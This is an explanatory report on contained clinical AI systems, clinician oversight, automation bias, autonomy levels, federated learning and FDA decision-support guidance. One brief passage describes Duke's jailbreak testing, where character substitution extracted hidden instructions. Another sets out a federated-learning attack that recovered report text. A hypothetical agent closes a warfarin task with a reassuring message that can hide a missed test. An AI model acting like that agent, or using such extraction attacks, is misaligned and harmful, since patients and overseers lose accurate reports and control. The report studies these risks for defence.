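# Clinical AI in contained data environments with clinician oversight

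## Clinical decision support and the two safeguards placed around it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. The most familiar example is a warning that two prescribed drugs interact dangerously. Newer programs read scans, estimate a patient's risk of becoming seriously ill, or answer medical questions in ordinary prose. Any of these tools can be wrong, so hospitals and regulators rely on two safeguards. They confine the software to a stated task, approved data and a computing environment under their control, and they require a clinician to judge its output before it affects anyone.

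Breast screening is one example of such a system. The data are X-ray images of a woman's breasts, taken by a radiographer. They go to a model, a program whose settings developers have fitted to many earlier mammograms. Its advice is a score for how suspicious the images look, often with marks on particular areas. A radiologist reads the images with the score at hand and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

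An error can start at any of those points or between them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives an example from the microscope slides that doctors use to diagnose a bone-marrow cancer. A model gives a 52% chance that a cell is a plasma cell and a 48% chance that it is a different, immature cell. The screen shows only "plasma cell", so the person deciding never learns that the two probabilities were nearly equal.

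A hospital also has to choose when the clinician sees the software's advice. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a concurrent workflow, where the score is on screen from the start, from a sequential one, where the clinician reviews the case before seeing the score. Only the sequential workflow provides evidence of what the clinician would have thought alone.

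### Rules, single-purpose models and language models

The oldest kind of decision support follows rules that people wrote, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. When such a system makes a mistake, someone can usually find the faulty or missing rule.

Single-purpose models are trained to do one job. Some mark possible polyps during a colonoscopy or detect a blocked brain artery on a scan after a stroke. Others use the patient's record to estimate the risk of a condition such as sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Nobody wrote the rules these models apply, so they must be tested on patients to find out how well they work.

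General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, respond to almost any request, whereas developers validate task-specific systems for a narrow diagnostic use. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* warns that a language model's reliability may vary between clinical contexts. Language models can also invent references or summarise records inaccurately.

The kinds of decision support differ in how hard they are to check, which matters a good deal for the second safeguard, clinician oversight. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests this may be why AI help has improved detection in scans more clearly than open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez labels this a hypothesis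 that no trial has tested. Risk scores don't fit this scheme neatly, because a sepsis score comes from a single-purpose model but gives the clinician no spot on an image to check.

### Measuring how often the advice is right

A test can miss disease or raise a false alarm, and the standard metrics measure these errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

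The MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported or standard reading, supplies numbers to practise on. As Sánchez reports them, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 surfaced before the next screening round. So about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, and the sensitivity was 80.5%. The specificity was 98.5%. That sounds nearly perfect, but 1.5% of the 992 women without cancer is about 15 false alarms. Of the 21 or so women whom radiologists would call back, 6 have cancer, which makes the positive predictive value about 30%. (These figures describe the radiologist and the software working together. The software's own could look quite different.)

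Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it rises to about 86% in a clinic where one woman in ten has cancer. A tool that looks excellent among very sick patients can therefore produce many false alarms on a general ward, where the condition is rarer. Researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alarm used at hundreds of American hospitals, on 38,455 hospital stays and found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave about seven false alarms for each true one.

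Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not show most of this. A program that cleared every woman in the screening example without looking at any images would be right 99.2% of the time. Gitau makes the same point about bone marrow, where plasma cells may be as few as 1% of the cells on a slide but decide the diagnosis.

### Why contain the system, and why have a clinician review it

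Contained deployment limits the data the software can access, the actions it can take and the information it can leak. The mammography model might receive images only from approved machines and return a score only to the radiologist's workstation, with no way to book a biopsy or send the images outside the hospital.

The argument for limiting what a model sees is that a test result only supports using the model on inputs like those in the test. According to Gitau, a good result shows that the model agreed with one group of experts on one sample of cases recorded under particular conditions. Limiting what a model can do caps the damage a wrong output can cause by itself. These limits matter more for agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls for explicit permissions, a list of approved tools and a log of everything the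 agent does. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, add that an agent should have no way to change its own permissions. Leaks are also a concern because patient records are confidential and a clinician can paste any part of one into a language model.

Even a perfectly contained model can give wrong advice, such as by missing a tumour. The second safeguard, known as human-in-the-loop, is meant to catch such errors by requiring a person to review an AI output before it affects a patient. One reason for this requirement is that a named, licensed clinician can be held responsible for a decision. Gitau quotes the World Health Organization's principles for health AI, under which "the final decision should remain with humans".

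The other reason is that people and software tend to fail differently. Clinicians get tired and interrupted, and they can weigh only a few possibilities at once. Software can use only recorded information, and its performance can slip unnoticed when the patients or the equipment change. If their errors are independent, together they will miss much less. For example, if the software and the radiologist each miss one cancer in five, together they would miss one in 25. But if the radiologist simply goes along with the software, they would still miss one in five.

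There are also errors that even the most careful reviewer could not catch. Doctors saw the sepsis alarms one patient at a time, and Sánchez points out that nobody in that position can judge how a model performs across a whole population.

Some people doubt that the human reviewer will be worth keeping. In August 2026, TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reported on a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, which predicted that AI alone would probably give better care in the cognitive parts of medicine than physicians would, whether or not they used AI. The writers included the head of an AI health company and the investor Vinod Khosla, so they have a stake in the answer. Still, they raise the right question, which is whether the human check improves on what the software would have done alone.

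### Automation bias

The main threat to clinician oversight is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. This bias leads to commission errors, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to notice or act because the system didn't prompt them.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines contained one drug that was plainly unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the software correctly warned about this drug. For another three, it gave no warning, and the students knew it was switched off. For the last three, it failed to warn about the unsafe drug and raised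 an alert about a safe one.

With the software off, students missed the unsafe drug in 49.1% of cases. When the software was on but gave no alert, they missed it in 77.8%, and the difference is due to omission errors. Commission errors rose more steeply. Students left out the safe drug in 7.4% of cases without the software and in 64.3% when it gave a false alert against that drug. The experimenters had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system.

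The participants were students, few of whom had any training in electronic prescribing, and the support was wrong in half of the cases where they had it, so the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen on a working ward. The finding that automation bias occurs without special pressure does seem likely to carry over. Neither interruptions nor longer and more complicated cases changed the effect, although many researchers had expected it only in people juggling several tasks. Failure to check the relevant information is not always the cause, since Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people consulted all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

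It would be a mistake to conclude that prescribers are better off without alerts. When the warnings were correct, students missed only 8.3% of the unsafe drugs. If every missed danger and every wrongly withheld drug counts as one error, these rates put the break-even point at about one case in three: software that fails less often than that leaves fewer errors than no software. (The sum is crude. It treats withholding a harmless drug as equal to giving a potentially lethal one, and it assumes that people's trust stays the same whatever the failure rate.)

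Commission errors also affect real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, recounts a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Omission errors are harder to spot afterwards because they leave no bad advice on file. According to *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, they arise when clinicians take a missing alert or a low-risk score as reassurance. Clinicians could easily read a low score on a mammogram this way.

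### Five levels of clinical autonomy

How much clinician oversight is needed depends on what the software may do by itself. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November, proposed a five-level scale. Liu and Liu grade a task together with the action attached to it, in the workflow where a hospital uses it, so one product can be at A1 for one task and A3 for another.

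| Level | What the software does | Who authorises each case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | The clinician decides and acts | Arranging a patient's past test results in order |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends, warns or estimates | The clinician decides and acts | A score on a mammogram; a drug-interaction alert |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that is ready to carry out | The clinician approves it before release | A drafted set of orders awaiting a signature |
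| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within limits that people set beforehand | Nobody, case by case | Insulin-dose instructions sent straight to a patient |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Runs care over time and adapts the plan | Nobody, case by case | Independent management of heart failure |

The example at A3 already exists. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta describes UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025 for adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set UpDoc's targets and limits, and UpDoc can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. A4 is still an aim. Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an opinion article by an emergency physician who has joined an AI company, says the US government is inviting proposals for AI that would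 manage heart failure independently.

Decision support in which the clinician keeps every decision covers levels A0 to A2. This section concerns those levels, mainly A1 and A2, where both safeguards apply and the software's advice can do real harm if the reviewer misses an error. The most important boundary is between A2, where Liu and Liu require "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before anything happens, and A3, where the software acts without it. The requirement that authorization be informed is easily broken. If a doctor signs drafted orders without reading them, a nominally A2 system is operating as A3. Automation bias makes this more likely.

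Approving a list of permitted actions in advance may not be enough. In their paper on agents, Liu and Liu imagine an agent managing the care of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect needs regular testing. The patient is travelling when a test falls due. The agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine, and closes the task. Each step is defensible under the protocol, but closing the task can delete the only reminder that the test is still due.

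A narrow task does not by itself put a system below the line. Sánchez describes a program, tested in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, that screens for eye damage without a specialist reading the images at the point of care. Its task is very narrow, yet the program operates without the second safeguard.

The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still need to find out whether different people would grade the same system alike. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* offers another scale, from L0 to L5, and also places the critical step where advice gives way to delegated action, which is its Level 3. The American Medical Association's non-binding framework of October 2026, as Kallur summarizes it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, evaluates an AI by its function and the evidence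 supporting it rather than by numbered levels. The AI's authority can grow or shrink as the evidence changes.

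## How a contained clinical AI system is built

Three hospitals have published detailed accounts of language-model systems that they run themselves. Stanford Medicine in California built ChatEHR, Duke University Health System in North Carolina built Scout, and Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels built an assistant around an open model. All three systems work inside the electronic health record, the software that holds a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions. They mostly operate at levels A0 and A1, where they find and summarise information and a clinician decides what to do.

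A contained clinical AI system needs separate limits on where the computing happens, which records and documents the model can read, which tasks it accepts, what it can change, and when its version can change. A system can be strict about one of these and loose about another.

### One question, from the record to the screen

ChatEHR's users at Stanford ask questions such as whether a patient has had chemotherapy recently. *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (Stanford HAI, 2025) and *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describe the steps between such a question and its answer.

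1. The doctor opens ChatEHR in the patient's chart and chooses which kinds of data to include and how far back to go.
2. ChatEHR takes the doctor's login and the patient's identity from the record system.
3. A data service fetches the chosen part of the record, mostly in a standard exchange format called FHIR, and converts it into text that suits a language model.
4. A router picks a model. If the record is too long for the model to take in at once, the platform splits it, processes the pieces in parallel and combines the results.
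5. The request passes through a gateway that Stanford hosts, which checks authorisation and keeps a log whichever company's model is in use.
6. The model receives the record, the question and a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions. The prompt tells it to answer only from this patient's notes and to say so when they don't contain the answer.
7. The answer appears in a chat window, where the doctor can rate it with a thumbs up or down.

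Most answers arrive within 20 seconds. The slowest take about 50, and two-thirds of that time goes on assembling the record.

The doctor still has to check the answer. With ChatEHR, this meant searching the chart by hand, because links from each fact to its place in the record were still a planned feature when Shah and colleagues wrote. Scout attaches a citation to every claim, and clicking the citation opens the source note or test result, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

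### Where the computing happens

If a clinician pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot, the notes leave the hospital. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to using language models in healthcare, rules out public chatbots because they typically log what users type and use it for retraining. A hospital can instead run a model on its own machines or rent a private part of a cloud company's service.

Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on a $400,000 on-site server, according to Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. The system needs no outside internet connection to retrieve records or write answers. The hospital keeps its procedures and guidelines in a private Microsoft cloud, which the assistant reaches through a secured gateway, but no patient data go there. *Bridging the gap* says local hosting is often too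 expensive. Griot and colleagues put the hardware for a smaller model, adequate for much searching and summarising, at under $50,000, so the expense depends a good deal on the size of the model.

Stanford uses a private cloud for SecureGPT, a chat application it launched in January 2024. *Development of secure infrastructure for advancing generative artificial intelligence research in healthcare* (Ng, Helzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford extended that service to researchers' own programs. Stanford has a business associate agreement with Microsoft, the contract that American privacy law requires when an outside company handles patient data. Dedicated network circuits carry the data to Microsoft's machines without crossing the public internet. The service keeps none of the data and does not use them to change the model. A hospital can inspect its own network, but it depends largely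 on the contract for assurance about what happens on the vendor's machines.

SecureGPT was safe but inconvenient because staff had to copy text from the chart and paste it in. This limited its use for long records and is partly why Stanford built ChatEHR.

Both arrangements protect confidentiality but do not ensure correct answers. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested open models that a hospital can run locally. Several of them accurately retrieved facts from patients' records without sending data outside the hospital. Clinically significant errors remained, and the study recommends such models only as support for clinicians.

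### Secure research environments

Developers also need patient records to train and test models. Sending each research team a copy creates more places from which the data can leak. England's policy is instead to have researchers work on the data where it is held. *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) set out guidelines for making secure data environments the default way to use National Health Service records for research.

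An analyst first applies for access. According to NHS England's *Transparency Notice*, staff vet the applicant and the research purpose and check that the request is lawful. A data sharing agreement follows, and the analyst then works on a desktop inside the environment. NHS England requires researchers to submit every output for checking before they download or share it. OpenSAFELY, a platform that works on the same principle, releases only aggregated results, according to its *Permitted Outputs Policy*.

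These rules follow a scheme called the Five Safes, which NHS England's *Security and privacy* lists as safe people, projects, settings, outputs and data. The scheme separates questions that are easy to confuse. For example, a trained and trustworthy researcher may propose a project that the data's owners should refuse, and an approved project may produce a table with so few patients in one cell that a reader could recognise one of them.

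AI makes output checking harder because the output may be a model, and a checker can't read millions of parameters line by line for anything that identifies a patient, as they could with a table. Ng and colleagues also warn that language models given extra training on clinical data are more open to attacks that extract private information. NENC SDE's *SDE disclosure control and output checking policy*, which covers north-east England and north Cumbria, applies to models and code as well as tables and charts.

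Output checkers look for disclosure of patient data, so a model that predicts badly, or works only for the patients in that dataset, can still pass.

### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google devised the method for mobile phones and described it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In each round, a central server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains the model further on its own data and returns the updated parameters. The server then averages the updated parameters to produce the model for the next round.

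The average gives more weight to participants with more data:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here *K* is the number of hospitals, *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of training examples at hospital *k*, and *n* is the total across all hospitals. The *w* with a superscript *k* on the right stands for the parameters that hospital *k* returns, and the *w* on the left is the new shared model.

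Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans. After a round of local training, one parameter is 0.90 at the first hospital, 0.60 at the second and 0.40 at the third. The server weights each value by the hospital's share of the scans, which gives 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.51, and does the same for every other parameter. A plain average would have been 0.63. The weighting gives the smallest hospital little influence, so if it treats an unusual group of patients, the shared model may serve them poorly.

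Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025), in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, tried the method at eight German university hospitals. The project covered 8,104 heart CT scans, only a small fraction of them labelled by experts, and aimed to take measurements for planning valve replacements. With a common type of image network, models trained at one hospital misplaced landmarks around the valve by an average of 4.27 mm on scans from other hospitals. Federated training reduced this to 3.75 mm.

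The same network got worse at outlining calcium deposits. At other hospitals, its overlap with the experts' outlines fell from 0.644 to 0.391, where 1 is a perfect match. A newer type of network improved on that task, from 0.466 to 0.692. So federated training can help a model work at new hospitals, but the benefit depends on the network and the task. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, which used surgical records from two centres, the federated models performed better than those trained at one centre and about as well as models trained on the pooled data.

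Keeping the data apart means that the developers can't look at them. If a hospital labels its scans carelessly, it damages the shared model, and nobody elsewhere can open the scans to find the errors. Tölle and colleagues worked around this by comparing the relative positions of the landmarks across hospitals, which reveals outliers without disclosing anything about a patient. Training can also be slow. The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* notes that each round can only go as fast as the slowest participant, and cites a skin-cancer project whose experiments took several days.

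Federated learning doesn't guarantee privacy either, because the updates contain information about the training data. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the start that, with a simple model that counts words, an update can reveal exactly which words a person typed.

In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much clinical text could leak. They simulated six participants training a small language model, with a malicious central server operator who had altered the model before sending it out. From the participants' updates alone, they recovered between 31% and 44% of the text sequences, each a stretch of a report 32 word-pieces long, word for word. Training on larger batches of text reduced the leak only modestly.

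Parampottupadam and colleagues present these rates as an upper bound, since they switched off every defence. Hospitals could detect the tampering, which enlarged the model by about 1.4%, by comparing the model they receive with a published reference. They could also add a little random noise to their updates, or combine them cryptographically so that the server can recover only the total. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise describes a gap between laboratory attacks and the risk in realistic deployments, though it still treats the threat as serious. A hospital joining a federated project would benefit from asking which defences are switched on.

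### Which records the model may read

Once a model is in use, the next boundary determines whose records it can retrieve. At Saint-Luc, a clinician opens the assistant from a patient's chart, and the record system issues an access token, a digital pass that limits what the assistant can retrieve. The token's scope depends on the clinician's role, the selected patient and the permissions the hospital has set for the application, so the assistant can't show clinicians anything they couldn't already open.

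This prevents the software from being used to bypass the hospital's access rules. Between January and April 2026, Duke's security team tried to make Scout reveal one patient's data while working in another patient's record, and failed. But the review found that an earlier, standalone version of Scout relied on the record system to decide who could see which patient and did not enforce the rule itself. Duke fixed this before the wider launch.

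Another way to limit access is to give the model a fixed set of tools for reading the record. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, where GPT-4.1 could reach the hospital database only through purpose-built tools. The model consistently chose the right tools for six infection-control tasks, but the test covered only eight patients.

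Limiting what the model reads creates a risk of omissions. Saint-Luc's assistant selects up to 20 of the hospital's documents, stopping at 50,000 characters, plus the ten most recent from other providers in the region. During the pilot, its index also lacked pathology results, which caused at least one reported omission. One doctor reported a factual error with the comment "She received cisplatin" (a chemotherapy drug). Another wrote that the assistant had no access to the patient's cancer history. A doctor who asked this system about recent chemotherapy could have received a confident answer based on an incomplete record.

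Cost can also move this boundary. At Duke, the median cost was $1.51 for a task that searched a patient's whole history and $0.13 for one that covered 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke gradually replaced the unlimited search with a two-year window. The median cost of a task fell, but searches no longer covered anything that happened more than two years earlier.

Audit logs record who asked what about which patient. Each Scout task produces a log entry linking one user, one record, one response and its citations. If an employee looks up a neighbour out of curiosity, the log makes the employee traceable, as long as nobody can secretly edit it, but it doesn't prevent the lookup if the employee has permission to open the record. Duke's reviewers asked for logging that others could verify independently, so the developers sent prompts and responses to a separate system for protected health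 information.

### Which documents the model may answer from

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model passages from a chosen collection and asks it to answer from them. Someone first has to select the documents, divide them into passages and build a searchable index. When a question arrives, the system searches the index and sends the best-matching passages to the model along with the question.

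Two common ways to search are keyword search and vector search. Keyword search finds passages that contain the words in the question. Vector search converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar lists, and finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Saint-Luc uses vector search for its own procedures and guidelines, and keyword search for medical literature.

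Saint-Luc's team keeps a local copy of parts of PubMed, a public database of medical research, and physicians suggest which parts to include. The model writes a search query and picks three documents from the results by their titles, and the software adds them to the prompt. Because the copy is local, the search itself reveals nothing to an outside company. The screen lists the retrieved documents with links, so the clinician can open them without leaving the record.

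A closed collection excludes web pages that hospital staff have not assessed, and a source list drawn from the retrieved files makes invented references much less likely. But the search can miss the right document (three titles provide little information), and the model can misinterpret the one it gets. In the Brussels pilot, the assistant correctly retrieved the raw data for a bleeding-risk score but misinterpreted parts of the score, including the item for bleeding. Its output for one doctor also included a claim that a patient was being considered for palliative care. The doctor said this was true, but it appeared nowhere in the notes.

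Shah and colleagues at Stanford checked for such errors in 719 summaries that ChatEHR produced between September and December 2025. The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). Half of the summaries had at most one error of either kind. In an earlier sample, typical errors included events in the wrong order, confused numbers and actions credited to the wrong person.

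The checker was itself a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared each piece of a summary with up to 200 similar passages from the record, so it could count a true statement as a hallucination if the supporting passage wasn't among them. It could also miss real errors.

Duke's figures look much better. Yeh and colleagues report that people who manually reviewed 187 of Scout's claims, from a randomised trial in late 2025, found no fabricated content. The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Finding none in 187 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, and at that rate a summary making 40 claims would contain 0.6 fabrications on average, close to Stanford's count. (This is a rough calculation that treats the claims as independent, and Stanford counted errors per summary rather than per claim.)

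Citations depend on ordinary software working properly. In May 2026, Duke's developers found that the part of Scout that gathers evidence could fail midway through a task. Scout checked for evidence too early to detect such a failure, so in principle it could have written an answer without supporting evidence. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before each release.

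### Which tasks and patients the system accepts

A single-purpose tool can reject inputs it was not designed for. Mammography software, for example, might read the label that the X-ray machine attaches to each image and reject a chest X-ray. This stops obvious misuse, but an unusual breast image with an ordinary label would still get through.

Stanford applies a similar idea to language models. Each of what it calls "automations" combines a fixed prompt with fixed kinds of data to do one job. One looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians gave its suggestions positive feedback 81% of the time. Because the task is known in advance, the team can build a test set with clinician-approved answers. A fixed task can still be hard. In Stanford's early pilots, two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of the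 shift summaries written for nurses were.

An open chat window is much harder to confine. Shah and colleagues sorted ChatEHR's queries into 849 clusters of medical tasks and concluded that no set of tests could cover them all. Griot and colleagues built their assistant mainly to improve access to information, but users asked for possible diagnoses in a quarter of the pilot conversations. Yeh and colleagues say that Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but in 14.7% of its 80,465 tasks, users asked it to evaluate something or work something out from the record, which goes beyond finding and summarising.

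Developers usually use the system prompt to make a model refuse out-of-scope questions. ChatEHR's prompt tells the model not to fill gaps with assumptions or general medical knowledge. Stanford chose it from three candidates after a physician scored the answers each one produced to five questions about each of ten patient records. But a model may fail to follow its prompt, so the prompt is a weaker barrier than an access token, which the record system enforces whatever the model writes. Duke's testers also tried jailbreaks, prompts intended to make a model ignore its instructions. Monitoring software detected these attempts, but one that substituted characters extracted more of Scout's hidden instructions than the developers intended. The developers fixed this before the wider launch.

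Duke also controls the prompts that people save and share, which it calls SmartTasks. A clinician can use a personal SmartTask freely but must review every output. It can be shared with up to about five users only after a local team sees a success rate above 85% on accuracy, completeness and relevance across at least five patients. Sharing it with up to about 20 users requires at least 30 evaluated runs, and wider sharing requires approval from the health system and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, users had run 752 SmartTasks, of which only two had completed this last stage.

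Duke has not independently validated these thresholds, and the first one looks lenient. If each case either passes or fails, a task that goes wrong for one patient in four would still pass all five cases about 24% of the time.

### What the system may write or order

ChatEHR can read the record through its connection, Scout returns a written response, and Griot and colleagues describe the Brussels assistant as non-interventional. A wrong answer from any of these systems can therefore do little unless someone acts on it.

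An error can still reach the record if a clinician copies the model's text into the chart. About 14.5% of Scout tasks asked for a clinical document or note. In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for hospital discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. They caught it before clinical use, and no affected text entered a patient's chart. Duke fixed the problem by making the model copy medication details word for word and do no dose calculations, first in that prompt and later for all users.

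If an error like that got into a chart, the next search could retrieve it as a source. The new answer would then cite a real note, and a clinician who followed the link would find that the note matched the answer.

### How the version stays fixed

A locked model keeps the same parameters until the developer tests and releases a new version. Without locking, a hospital could test one model in March and unknowingly rely on a different one in June. Locking also lets investigators trace a bad answer to the model that produced it.

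Saint-Luc, which notified Belgium's medicines agency of the assistant as an in-house medical device, has the more complete procedure. Its team tests each new model on medical exam questions and on the hospital's own standard tasks. Volunteer physicians then use the model in clinical work for a fixed period, and the hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to release it to everyone. Exam questions are a poor test of whether a model can read a messy record, so the later stages probably matter more.

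A hospital that rents its models has less control, because the vendor can update or withdraw them. Stanford reruns an automation's test set whenever the underlying model changes, then decides whether to adjust the automation or switch to another model. This works for the seven automations, but the chat window has no fixed task to retest, so the team samples its logs and collects ratings from users.

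Ratings are a poor substitute. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users provide them, and the Brussels pilot collected 47 ratings for 815 eligible responses. One of the positive ratings came with a comment that the assistant had transcribed a surgical procedure inaccurately.

The system's behaviour can change even when the model's parameters are locked. Duke's medication fix changed Scout's behaviour through its instructions, and the two-year window changed what the model could read. Either kind of change could introduce a new error while the model's version number stayed the same, so changes to prompts, search settings and data sources are also reasons to retest.

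A locked model also does not adjust when its surroundings change. If a hospital adopts a new template for its notes, the model receives different text and may make different mistakes. This is a form of data drift, the gradual change in patients, equipment or practice that makes current data unlike the data used in development. Stanford checks for drift by periodically re-extracting some of the test patients' records and comparing them with the originals, which can reveal a broken data feed or a change in how staff write their notes.

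## What regulators require of the software and its human reviewer

American and European law both rely on clinicians to review an AI system's advice. In the United States, software may fall outside medical device regulation if a clinician can check its reasoning. In the European Union, most diagnostic AI is regulated as a medical device, and its maker will also have to design it so that people can oversee it.

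### The four American criteria

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, so it has no say over software that falls outside the definition. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the FDA's current guidance, gives the four criteria that software must meet to qualify:

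1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
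4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

All four criteria concern what the manufacturer intends the software to do. The first two are about inputs. For example, a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device. The third excludes any software that advises patients directly.

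Criterion 4 makes clinician oversight a condition of exemption. The FDA recommends that manufacturers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show when a patient's data are incomplete. Software can fail this criterion solely because of inadequate disclosure. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users have plenty of time, but it is still a device because the manufacturer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the training and validation data, or the variables that drove each recommendation.

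### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision with another version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows manufacturers how the agency interprets the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Lawyers disagreed about what had changed.

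Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer failed Criterion 3. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), developers seemed to have to offer a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. Under the revised guidance, a specific output or directive still fails Criterion 3, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion". The software is still a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) interprets the revision to mean that software with a single recommendation can now be exempt, which goes further than the FDA's wording. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion if it sees a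 need. Covington observes that the guidance also doesn't define how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. In 2022 it held that any risk score for a specific disease failed Criterion 3. It now says it will not enforce the rules against, for example, a tool that estimates future cardiovascular risk from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It is unclear where the cutoff falls between 24 hours and "future".

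The FDA kept its definition of automation bias, including commission and omission errors, and moved the discussion from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. It dropped its 2022 warning that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer, because the user is more likely to accept it without considering other information. In the same revision, the agency stopped enforcing the rules against some single answers.

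The dispute over time-critical software is easier to settle. The National Law Review lists the removal of time-critical use from Criterion 3 among the ways the FDA loosened its position, whereas Covington considers the overall approach unchanged. The FDA's text supports Covington. Under Criterion 4, the agency states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The 2022 guidance contained the same exclusion. Since software must meet all four criteria, taking urgency out of Criterion 3 exempts nothing. (A later passage lists urgency as something the FDA "considers", which on its own could suggest a factor to weigh rather than a bar.)

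Cooley also objects that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is weak evidence, but there is better evidence from medicine. Lyell and colleagues produced the bias using prescribing alerts, without special time pressure, and the FDA lists drug-interaction and allergy alerts among its exempt functions. So excluding urgent software from the exemption removes some of the risk of automation bias, but probably leaves much of it in exempt software.

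### A guideline matcher, a sepsis alarm and an image reader

The FDA's examples include all three of these tools. If an example of a device doesn't mention a criterion, the FDA tells readers to assume the software meets it.

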